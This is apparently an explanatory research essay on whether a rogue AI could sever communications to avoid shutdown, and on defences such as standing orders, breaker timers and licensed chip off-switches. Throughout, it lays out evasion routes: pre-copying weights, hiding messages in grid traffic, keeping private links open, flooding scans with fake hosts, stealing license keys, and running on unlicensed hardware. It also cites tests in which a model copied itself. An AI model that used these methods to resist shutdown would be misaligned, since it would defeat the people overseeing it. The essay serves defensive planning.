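Cloned voices weaken the check people use most, recognizing a colleague. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. Later that year an executive at Ferrari received calls in a good imitation of the chief executive's voice. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before, and the caller, who didn't know, hung up. An AI that had read both men's email might have known the answer.

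These checks take time, and staff who have never practiced them may skip them in an emergency. A company could build the habit by requiring a code in every drill and occasionally sending a forged order to see who obeys it.

### How much could an AI cut off, and for how long?

The best argument that an AI could stop people from communicating for a long time is that small actions have caused very large failures. One command disconnected every Facebook data center, and one deleted filter took down Rogers. A skilled AI could prepare many such failures in advance and trigger them together. It could also attack again after each repair, whereas Facebook and Rogers had no attacker interfering with their repairs. Networks in different countries often use the same equipment, so an AI might disable several of them by exploiting one unknown flaw.

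An AI could make the damage last by destroying equipment. The attack on Viasat's modems took less than a day, but some wind farms were offline for weeks. Replacing modems, routers or satellite terminals in many countries at once would probably exhaust the stock of spares, and manufacturers would have to organize deliveries without their usual communications.

But none of these failures cut everyone off. Rogers could still reach Bell and TELUS, German grid operators had other links, and most of MEO's customers kept their service. People need only one working channel, so the AI has to block them all, just as defenders had to block all of Conficker's.

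Some channels are also hard for software to attack. A basic shortwave radio has no internet connection, and its signal doesn't pass through any company's equipment. An AI could jam it with a powerful transmitter, but people can locate the transmitter and switch it off. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine may have spent 19 months preparing, yet they reached only three companies, which restored power the same day.

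That record may not be a reliable guide to an AI that can prepare many attacks at once. A very capable AI could plausibly cut off most ordinary communication in a region for hours or a few days, or one particular network for weeks. Cutting every link between the major cloud companies for weeks would far exceed anything that has happened so far.

Cutting only some communications could still delay eradication. Suppose 50 sites each have three independent channels for receiving a shutdown order, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of disabling each channel. On average, about 44 sites would receive the order, enough to take away most of the AI's computing power. The chance that all 50 would receive it is only about 1 in 800. The AI would keep the remaining six or so sites until couriers could deliver the order.

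The attack would be less effective if only a few organizations had to talk to one another. In case B, perhaps three to ten companies host the copies. If each company gave two people a satellite phone and a printed list of codes, the AI would have to cut off at most 20 people. Some of them could also meet in person within an hour or so, since Amazon's headquarters in Seattle and Microsoft's in Redmond are about 15 miles apart.

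## How far would cutting communications hinder the AI itself?

A wide outage would largely stop an AI from spreading between sites, earning money or influencing people at a distance. But copies whose whole model sits inside one building would keep running for as long as they had power. If even one slow link survived, copies could still send each other short messages.

### What a distributed AI uses networks for

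The table assumes that internet and phone links have failed across a wide area and that the AI has kept no links of its own. It is based on how these activities ordinarily work, since nobody has observed a distributed AI during an outage.

| Use | What it requires | What happens in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Links between the chips that share it | Continues if they are all at one site, stops if they are at several |
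| Copying weights to new hosts | Tens of gigabytes or more per copy | Continues inside a site, stops between sites |
| Coordinating copies | Short messages | Continues inside a site, stops between sites |
| Renting machines | A cloud company's website and a working payment | Stops |
| Breaking into machines | Many exchanges with the target | Continues inside a site |
| Moving money | Banks or cryptocurrency networks | Stops |
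| Deceiving people | Phone, email or chat | Stops, except on screens and alarms in the building |
| Operating distant equipment | A steady connection | Stops, though the equipment may carry on with its last instructions |

Some of these losses would take time to matter. Cloud companies usually bill monthly, so an AI in case B that couldn't move money for three days would probably keep its machines. The effect on deception would be immediate, because staff without phone service couldn't receive forged calls.

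In Smith and colleagues' scenario for RAND's crisis exercises, the rogue agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. An AI that directed such equipment from a distant data center would lose control of it in a communications outage. It could avoid this by running a small copy of itself on a nearby computer, if that copy was capable enough.

An isolated AI would still have a lot of computing power at a large site. Amazon's New Carlisle equipment draws enough power to run roughly 100,000 servers, assuming about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight AI chips. If each server hosted a copy of the AI, all the copies could keep working together over the building's own network.

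### Models split between sites

A language model is a stack of layers, and data must pass through all of them to produce each token. When a model is too big for one chip, engineers divide it among several. How they divide it determines whether those chips can be in different places.

One method splits every layer among all the chips, which then have to combine their results twice per layer. This works well inside a server. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PipeAxes* that a link with a 30-millisecond round trip would add 2.2 to 3.8 seconds of waiting to every token for models with 36 to 64 layers. A page of text would take 25 to 45 minutes.

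The other method gives each chip consecutive layers, so data cross each link only once per token. Guo and colleagues compressed the data to 1 to 3 kilobytes per token, which an ordinary internet connection can easily carry.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model among graphics cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, over real internet links of 331 and 76.5 megabits per second. Network transfers took 56.6 percent of the running time, compared with 17.8 percent in a data center. The measurements imply that each step took a little less than twice as long over the internet. Larger operators can also divide a model's work between sites. *PDD* (2026) describes one arrangement that spans two distant data centers, although some requests waited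 1 to 20 seconds for data to cross between them.

In case C, splitting a model across machines could let an AI run one too large for any single machine. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an ordinary gaming card has enough processing power to compute one step of a 176-billion-parameter model within a second. The card lacks the memory to hold the model, but a group of servers with a few gigabytes of graphics memory each can share it. This weakens the reassuring claim that the largest models cannot run on home computers.

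But a split model stops if it loses any of its parts. If 20 machines each hold one part and each is reachable 99 percent of the time, the model works about 82 percent of the time. If each is reachable 90 percent of the time, that falls to 12 percent. Spare machines holding the same parts would make the model more reliable. Poor connections can also slow it down. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, losing 0.3 percent of the data packets cut the output from 189 tokens per second to 42. Their own system spreads its traffic over several connections to limit this.

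An AI whose parts were already spread across several sites would disable itself if it cut the networks between them, so an AI that expected an outage would do best to keep each copy whole at one site.

### How long would copying take?

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The smaller Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's tests has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 54 gigabytes, or 432 billion bits.

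| What somebody sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 254 years |
| Weights of a 27-billion-parameter model | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 5 days | 14 years |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 13.5 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 30 hours | 3.4 years |
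| Traffic logs | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A list of 1,000 network addresses | 4 kilobytes | Instantly | Instantly | 32 seconds |
| A shutdown order | 1 kilobyte | Instantly | Instantly | 8 seconds |

A gigabit per second is a fast office connection, a megabit is a poor mobile one, and a modest shortwave data link can carry a kilobit. The times are minimums because interruptions and error checking would add to them.

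Slow links hamper copying far more than they hamper short messages, so the AI would regrow slowly between sites even if it faced no defenses. At 1 megabit per second, a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model could supply at most one new host every five days, whereas making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests.

This limit does not apply inside a site, where the local network would still be fast. An AI could also get around it by sending out its weights before the outage. It would then need only a one-kilobyte order to start the new copies, or no order at all if it had set them to start when the network failed. If the AI was a modified version of a public model, a new host might already have most of the file. A human helper could also carry the weights on a drive, and taking a terabyte on a six-hour car journey is equivalent to an average transfer rate of 370 megabits per second.

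Moving a copy's work is much easier than moving its model. As a model processes a long prompt, it builds up a working memory. Sending the working memory for a 32,000-token prompt at 250 megabits per second would take 103 to 275 seconds, according to Guo and colleagues. But a copy at a site about to close could instead send the text, about 130 kilobytes, for a copy elsewhere to process again. Sending the text would take about a second at 1 megabit per second.

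Copies of the AI need very little bandwidth to communicate. If 1,000 copies each sent one kilobyte an hour, they would use about 2.2 kilobits per second in total. Copies with identical weights and instructions might also be able to guess what the others would do.

The same is true of people, who could send orders over a slow link but not full traffic logs.

### Shutting down the internet to contain an AI

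Governments might cut networks to stop an AI from spreading. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer studied such measures because people were proposing "wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

In a November 2025 RAND study, Vermeer looked for measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and considered three ways to shut down the global internet. Each would require the cooperation of many other organizations, or control over them.

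| Method | Who would have to act | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes by which networks find one another | Most or all of the largest backbone companies, at nearly the same moment | Routes through smaller networks and private links |
| Shut down the root of the naming system | All 12 organizations that run its root servers | Numerical addresses and stored copies of the directory |
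| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, each of which sends its neighbors a list of the addresses it can reach. A few large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, form its backbone. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these companies, and many of them are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also automatically reverse or filter such a large change. Vermeer adds that a very capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controlled.

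Vermeer considers the naming system, which translates web names into numerical addresses, a somewhat more practical target. Nine of the 12 root server operators are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers went offline, most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other servers keep copies of the directory.

This method might also hurt people more than the AI. An AI could store the numerical addresses it needed, but many of the responders' tools depend on names. Facebook's engineers lost many of their diagnostic tools this way in 2021. So this method, though the easiest of the three to organize, could be the least useful.

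Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around, but Vermeer thinks nobody could complete it in time. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling only the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables would be more realistic, and would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

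Even a severe partial shutdown might leave the AI able to coordinate. Suppose it cut the speed available to each copy by 99 percent, from 1 gigabit per second to 10 megabits. Sending the 54-gigabyte model would then take 12 hours instead of 7 minutes, but a one-kilobyte message would still arrive almost instantly. Vermeer expects physical disconnection to impede both the AI's spread and its coordination, but judging by these transfer times, it would probably impede the spread much more.

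All three methods would at best contain the AI, because copies inside data centers would keep running. Vermeer points out that somebody would still have to eradicate it by other means, and people would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

Cutting communications is worthwhile only if it slows the AI more than it slows the search for its hosts. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and investigators need ten days to find the hosts. By then there will be about 1,000 times as many copies. If cutting communications stretches the doubling time to five days and the search still takes ten, there will be only four times as many. But if it also stretches the search to 50 days, the number will again grow about 1,000-fold.

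Investigators could therefore collect customer records and send teams with written instructions to suspected sites before the government cut the network. Vermeer likewise concludes that planning with partners before a crisis could allow faster, less destructive local responses.

### Could an AI block people and keep its own links?

An AI would do better to block only the people hunting it and keep its own channels open. States already cut off most of their people while keeping selected users connected. In *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, York (2026) describes network shutdowns as a routine government measure and reports that the number in 2025 broke the record set in 2024.

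The most extensive recent case is Iran, where the government cut off the international internet on January 8, 2026, in response to protests, and again on February 28, when American and Israeli airstrikes began. The second shutdown lasted until May 26. According to *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026), it cut off about 90 million people, while officials and other favored users kept full access through "white SIM cards". State-backed phone companies also sold a "Pro Internet" service to a limited group.

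Iran took time to develop this system. Almost no traffic entered the country in the first days of the January shutdown, because the authorities had not yet set up a broad list of exceptions. In the weeks between the two shutdowns, traffic was about 25 percent of its earlier level, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) calls this an "allowlist" phase. During the second shutdown, approved traffic was far higher than in early January and kept growing.

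A central gateway made this possible. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, explain that domestic operators depend on a state company for their international connections. The company silently discarded traffic at the border, so networks under separate management became unreachable from abroad almost simultaneously. The number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000. Many of those still visible belonged to the mobile network's core, hosting companies and the state's backbone. Iran has also built a domestic network to keep government and critical services running during such shutdowns.

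Russia has a similar system for mobile internet, which it often restricts because of drone attacks. Nakanune.ru's *В центре Москвы работает режим "белых списков"* (2026) reported that in late October 2026, phones in central Moscow could reach only approved sites during two international meetings, while voice calls and home internet worked normally. By November the approved list had about 900 entries, according to *Работают даже при отключении мобильного интернета* (2026).

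These cases show that selective denial is feasible for a state that controls the operators. An AI would have to get similar control by hacking the operators' systems. It would need access to the equipment that carries most of a country's traffic, and rules precise enough to separate its own messages from everyone else's. It would also have to keep that access while engineers tried to take it back. Iranian operators had to follow the government's orders, whereas engineers fighting an AI could reset a router by hand or unplug it.

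The number of companies the AI would have to break into depends on the country. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) describes an Iranian shutdown as an order to a small number of companies. The United States has many independent networks and no single gateway, so an AI would have to control far more equipment there. If a government sheltering the AI did the blocking for it, the AI's task would be easier, but only within that government's territory.

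An AI could more simply leave the network running and attack the services people use on it, such as a company's email, chat and login systems. It would not have to control any network operator, and its copies could keep using the network. But people who noticed could switch to another service, so this would work best in the first few hours.

Selective denial also leaves gaps. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* reports that Iran cracked down on approved users who shared their access. CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026) reports a complaint by Russia's security service that the servers of some approved sites also hosted VPNs, which let people reach blocked sites. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes an effort to remove VPN advertising and other banned material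 from approved sites. If responders found a link an AI had kept open for itself, they might be able to send their own messages over it.

Satellite internet is another gap in a communications shutdown. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy minister said that if the satellite service Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab reads this mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, since cutting the power would also stop hospitals, banks and the state's own operations. A power cut could also hinder an AI, whose hosts need electricity, but it would have the same drawback.

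An AI's own traffic would also be easier to notice once most other traffic had stopped. Madory was able to chart the approved traffic entering Iran, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka were able to name many of the networks that stayed reachable. Investigators could use similar measurements to look for an AI's surviving links, if they could still share the results. The AI could make this harder by hiding its messages in traffic it had reason to leave alone, such as the control signals of a power grid it depended on.

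The measurements can mislead, however. During Iran's shutdowns, 80 to 88 percent of the country's address blocks remained listed in the internet's routing tables, so anyone who checked only those tables would have thought Iran was still connected. After each shutdown, the number of visible machines rose to about 3.6 times its normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment that generated false replies, some from addresses that could not belong to any machine. An AI that controlled a gateway could similarly fill investigators' scans with millions of nonexistent hosts.

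Governments are usually in a better position than an AI to use selective denial. They could order operators to carry only emergency traffic, which would hamper the AI's spread without silencing the responders. They could also reopen the network in stages, as Iran did. Traffic there reached only 40 percent of the year's maximum on May 26, according to Cloudflare (2026). Two days later, it was at about 60 percent of its level before January 8, according to data cited by Filter.Watch (2026).

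A government would need to prepare its list of approved services before the emergency. Russia began compiling its list in 2025 and was still working out uniform rules for it in October 2026. In case B, a list that kept clouds connected for hospitals, banks and the responders' own tools might also keep copies of the AI connected, because the copies run on the same clouds.

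## Can sites be set to shut down without being told?

A site can shut down without hearing from anyone if its staff already have instructions, or if its machines stop whenever an expected signal fails to arrive. With either arrangement, an AI that cut communications could cause its own shutdown at that site. But ordinary outages would stop healthy machines too. No AI chip now on sale is known to stop when it misses a signal.

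### Why two operators can never be certain

Suppose copies of an AI run at sites in Dublin and Oslo, and each copy can restart the other. Maeve can shut down the Dublin site, and Lars can shut down the Oslo site. Neither wants to act alone, because a shutdown would be expensive and the remaining copy would soon restart the other. The network between the sites sometimes loses messages.

Maeve writes to Lars proposing that they both close at noon. The message arrives, but she doesn't know that, so she won't close yet. Lars realizes this and replies, but he doesn't know whether his reply arrived, and without it she will stay open. She confirms that it did, but then she doesn't know whether he got the confirmation, and the same problem recurs with every further message.

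Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Gray (1978), in *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems*, introduced it with two generals who can win only by attacking together, and whose messenger has to cross enemy territory. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of messages can guarantee that they act together. Suppose a plan did guarantee that two operators would shut down their sites together after a certain number of messages. Whoever sends the last message shuts down without knowing whether it arrived, so the other must shut down even if it gets lost. The plan would therefore work without that message. The same argument removes each earlier message until none are left. But then one operator would never have heard of the shutdown, so no such plan can exist.

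The operators lack common knowledge of the plan, which would mean that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that guaranteed joint action requires common knowledge, and that each delivered message adds at most one such level.

The proof rules out certainty, but people can often manage without certainty. If each message has an even chance of arriving, and Maeve sends ten and then closes regardless, Lars will miss all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. (This assumes that messages get lost independently. An AI that blocked the whole channel would stop all ten.)

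### The electronic mail game

Cautious people can fail to act even when they are almost certain. In Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players face one of two situations, and only one player learns which. In the case of the two sites, only Maeve can tell whether there is a rogue AI. If there is, her computer alerts Lars's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and this continues automatically until a message gets lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the two situations probabilities of 51 and 49 percent. Suppose the more likely situation is the one without a rogue AI, and one message in 100 gets lost.

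If Lars hears nothing, he can be about 99 percent sure that there is no AI, so he stays open. If Maeve has sent an alert and received no reply, either the alert got lost (a 1 percent chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (a 0.99 percent chance). Lars is therefore slightly more likely to have heard nothing, in which case he will stay open. If closing alone would harm her more than closing together would help her, she stays open too. Lars can reason the same way about his own unanswered reply, and Maeve about her next message. In theory neither ever closes, even after 50 messages have got through.

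In several experiments on close variants of the coordinated attack problem, cited in Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), many people acted after a limited number of messages. Lederman argues that the conclusion that no number of messages is enough depends on assuming that both players' rationality is common knowledge. Without that assumption, rational players can act after a few messages. Dropping it seems reasonable for two operators in a hurry, who would hardly reason through 50 levels of what the other knows.

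### When does an operator need assurance?

How sure Maeve has to be that Lars will close his site depends on what she would achieve by closing hers alone. Suppose closing costs each operator $30 million, and getting rid of the AI is worth $50 million to each. If either site stays open, the AI recovers completely. The table gives Maeve's result, and Lars's is the same with the roles reversed.

| | Lars closes | Lars stays open |
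|---|---|---|
| Maeve closes | Gains $20 million | Loses $30 million |
| Maeve stays open | 0 | 0 |

Maeve should close only if she thinks Lars is more than 60 percent likely to close too. An unanswered alert leaves her just under 50 percent sure that he received it, so she faces the problem in the electronic mail game. If closing cost only $10 million, she would need to be just 20 percent sure that he would close, and one unanswered alert would be enough.

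Now suppose each closure removes half of the AI's computing power, which saves each operator $40 million whether or not the other site closes.

| | Lars closes | Lars stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Maeve closes | Gains $50 million | Gains $10 million |
| Maeve stays open | Gains $40 million | 0 |

Closing leaves Maeve $10 million better off in either column. She doesn't need to know what Lars will do, and cutting the line between them would not change her decision. (If each closure saved her only $20 million, she would do better to stay open in both columns. She would then need an order or compensation, and more messages from Lars would not help.)

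Slowing an AI down mostly resembles the second table. Eradication is closer to the first, as is any shutdown in which closing one site would warn the remaining copies and give them time to move. The coordinated attack problem is therefore an obstacle to some multi-site shutdowns, but it doesn't apply to all of them.

### Instructions given in advance

The proof also assumes that the generals have no plan before the first message. Halpern and Moses state this formally as the condition that neither general attacks if no message gets through. *Common knowledge revisited* describes their more general result that, when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge without any communication. Operators therefore have to settle their plan while they can still communicate reliably.

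A standing order tells a site in advance what to do if a stated condition occurs. British prime ministers write similar orders in sealed letters, which tell the commander of each of the country's nuclear missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An order for a data center could be much more specific. For example, it might tell the shift manager to save customers' work, open and padlock certain breakers after 24 hours without outside contact, and restart only when two named people arrive in person.

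The condition has to be something the staff can observe for themselves and an AI would find hard to fake. If the order counts any working network connection as contact, an AI could keep the site open by letting a little traffic through each day. Requiring a conversation with a known person, or a code from a printed list, would be safer. Keeping the order on paper would make it harder for the AI to learn which condition to avoid triggering.

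The two sites might lose contact at different times. If Dublin lost contact at 9 a.m. and Oslo at 3 p.m., orders to close after 24 hours would take effect six hours apart, long enough for a fast AI to react. Orders to close at noon the next day would take effect at both sites together. An AI might be able to change the clocks on a site's computers, but a wristwatch that gained a second a day would be accurate enough for months. Even with an agreed time, only Dublin would close if Oslo never lost contact.

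Delegated authority is more flexible than an order written in advance, because a manager on site can respond to events the order doesn't cover. The manager would need written authority to act and protection from customers' claims. But managers at different sites will make different decisions, so delegation works better when each closure helps by itself than when all the sites must close at once.

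Gruetzemacher suggests that operators who can't be reached default to a shutdown. This suggestion applies to the most drastic class of containment, for which authorities would want very strong evidence but might not get it quickly. Such a default seems reasonable for a data center, but it would be alarming for an electricity grid, because an AI could then black out a country by cutting communications with the grid's control rooms.

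### Machines that stop when a signal stops

A fail-safe shutdown doesn't depend on anyone deciding to act. A dead man's pedal, for example, brakes a train if the driver's foot comes off it, whatever the reason. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to follow the same principle, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system by default. Gruetzemacher's precedents are automatic shutdowns of nuclear reactors, halts in stock trading when prices fall fast, and equipment that disconnects parts of a grid when the frequency leaves its normal range.

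All three respond to a measurement, but no measurement shows whether an AI has gone rogue. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and recommends deliberate escalation against a hostile AI because a hostile AI will adapt. But a breaker that trips when a signal is missing doesn't have to recognize what the AI is doing, so it may be more useful against a hostile AI than Gruetzemacher's division suggests.

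A data center could build a crude automatic shutdown from ordinary equipment, using a timer that opens the main breakers unless someone enters a new code each day. The timer would have to be separate from the building's control system, or an AI in that system could reset it. Barnett and colleagues include kill switches for chips among the data center controls they consider technologically ready.

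Building the check into the chips would be more ambitious. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues for this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that may be shielded or offline. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every AI chip.

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
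2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues licenses, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation it authorizes uses up one unit of the allowance.
6. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Someone who wanted to use the chip without a license would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

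### What an outage would do to licensed chips

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore contact. In the table's scenario, the issuer tops up each chip's license daily to cover three days of work at full speed, and then the site loses all outside contact.

| Time | What happens at the site |
|---|---|
| First day | Requests for new licenses fail, but the chips keep working |
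| Second day | Staff try a satellite link, or send the requests by courier on a storage device |
| Third day | Chips begin to stop, starting with those that went longest without a top-up |
| After three days | Every chip that has been working at full speed has stopped |
| Whenever a chip loses power | Its allowance returns to zero, and it stays off until a new license arrives |
| When contact returns | The chips send new requests and can start again |

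A large model split among many chips would fail as soon as one of them stopped, unless the AI could move the work to others. The rule about power would also help a technician on site, who would only need to cut power to the racks for a moment, because the chips would not restart when it came back on.

An AI that cut off communication with a site using such chips would therefore start a countdown on its own hardware. The copy there could stretch the time by running the chips more slowly, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. At a tenth of full speed, a three-day allowance would last a month, but the AI would still get only three days' worth of full-speed work from the chips.

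Spare licenses would delay the shutdown. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes an earlier design that would use software built into the chip and could store several licenses in advance to avoid needless interruptions. A site with a month of spare licenses would keep an isolated AI running for a month.

The AI's best response might be to block people's communications but let the licenses through. If a server renewed licenses automatically for every registered chip, an AI could cut off every phone in the country and keep running. Renewal therefore has to depend on a person at some point. The issuing server could, for example, stop unless two officials entered codes each day. Even then, licenses would not help anyone detect a rogue AI. A copy on a rented server would run on properly licensed chips, and until someone noticed it, the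 officials would have no reason to stop renewing the licenses.

### Forging or bypassing a license

An AI that stole the issuer's signing keys could issue itself unlimited licenses. Petrie proposes keeping the keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licenses could also require signatures from several independent parties. But if an AI cut those parties off from one another, they couldn't issue any licenses, and everyone's chips would stop, including the AI's.

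The hardware may be breakable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes a security expert who observed that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. Petrie would address this by using many blocks of several different designs, so that no single flaw would unlock a whole chip. This is untested because nobody has built such a chip.

Petrie is mainly worried about an organization with perhaps a billion dollars and physical possession of 10,000 or more chips. Such an organization could attack the chips with lasers or edit their circuits with ion beams. A rogue AI in someone else's data center would usually have only software access, so it would need human helpers to do this. It would probably look for a design flaw, steal the keys, or deceive the people who issue licenses.

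### What exists in 2026

These chips remain a proposal. Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its AI chips have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software might show a chip in a forbidden country, but Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia would have no technical means of turning it off. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for overseas cloud companies that break its new rule on installing the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

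American legislation hasn't required an off switch either. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 does not require manufacturers to add remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill for next year with operating licenses that would be much closer to Petrie's design.

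*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing as part of a worldwide system for pausing AI training, but acknowledges that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy. Petrie notes that the security blocks use standard components, which should make them easier to manufacture. But even if a manufacturer adopted them tomorrow, they would have to go into a future generation of chips. For the next few years, standing orders and timers on breakers are the only versions most sites could use.

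### How often would healthy sites shut down?

Suppose 200 sites have orders to shut down after losing outside contact for a set time, and each false alarm costs $10 million. The outage rates in this table are invented, but the pattern should hold for any realistic rates.

| Time without contact before shutdown | How often a site has such an outage | False alarms a year, all sites | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
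| 1 hour | Twice a year | 400 | $4 billion |
| 24 hours | Once in 10 years | 20 | $200 million |
| 72 hours | Once in 100 years | 2 | $20 million |

A one-hour limit looks unworkable. With the 24-hour limit, sites would lose $2 billion over a decade, which would be worthwhile if the shutdowns prevented more than $2 billion of harm in one real emergency during that time. Waiting longer gives the AI more time to act, but the delay matters less than usual because the AI would have difficulty spreading from an isolated site.

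Past outages suggest similar limits. Facebook's 2021 outage lasted almost six hours and Rogers's 2022 outage about 26, so neither would have triggered a 72-hour limit. Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted nearly three months and would have exceeded any limit in the table. One regional failure can also cut off many sites at once, so an average of 20 false alarms a year could mean 100 in one week and none for the rest of five years.

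Requiring a security alert as well as an outage would reduce false alarms. If an unrelated alert coincided with one outage in 50, the 20 false alarms a year would fall to one every two and a half years. But an AI that triggered no alert would then escape the shutdown.

Shutting down a data center that has lost all its connections may do less harm to hospitals and electricity grids than it first appears, because they have already lost its services. The extra harm comes when the network returns and the site is slow to restart. By contrast, computers inside a hospital or a grid's control room would still be doing useful work when the fail-safe stopped them.

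The worst false alarm would come from a failure at the license issuer while the rest of the network was working normally. Chips all over the world would stop while customers were still using them. A similar but smaller failure happened in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile service for millions of people in Britain and Japan.

Designers could soften the effect by letting a chip whose license has run out keep working at reduced capacity, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests. That might keep a hospital's system running, but it would do the same for a rogue AI. Exempting hospitals altogether would create machines that never need a license, which would make them attractive hiding places for a rogue AI.

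Restarting also needs care, since an AI might come back with the other software. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers have a "safe mode" in which staff could check their systems before returning to normal operation. These checks would make the shutdown after every false alarm longer and more expensive.

### Who else could use the switch?

A fail-safe would give attackers a new way to do damage. They could cut a site's connections and wait for the time limit to pass, and the site would shut itself down. Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently. Keeping encrypted backups in several places would guard against this, but each backup could also be stolen.

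The people who issue licenses could misuse them as well. A government might refuse them to a foreign rival, a critical newspaper or a company that wouldn't pay a bribe. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries with an agreement. If several countries had to sign each license, none could issue one alone, but any country whose signature was essential could shut everybody down by refusing. Requiring signatures from any three of five countries would avoid this.

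If American chips needed permission from Washington to run, some foreign customers would presumably buy Chinese chips instead, and a shutdown that relied on licenses would not stop those. According to Jacobs, Nvidia chose to make Fleet Intelligence a pure monitoring tool partly to head off worries about kill switches under Nvidia's control.

### Hardware that never asks for permission

Chips already in use would not contain the security blocks, and nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. A software update might add some form of licensing to certain chip models. But the owner would have to install the update, and an AI that controlled the machine could try to block or remove it.

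The share of unlicensed hardware would fall quickly. If sales of AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, as they have recently, and every new chip had the blocks, older chips would make up about half of the total after nine months and a sixteenth after three years. The number of older chips would fall much more slowly, as machines wore out. Existing chips, equivalent to 17 million H100s, could run about two million copies of a large model.

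Most of that hardware is in data centers, where standing orders and timers could still work. Home computers, gaming cards, smuggled chips and forgotten servers are harder to shut down, because their owners have no instructions and no reason to want them. Cutting communications might then help an AI that had prepared for it, because the licensed chips would stop, including those defenders were using to hunt for the AI, while its copies on old machines would keep running.
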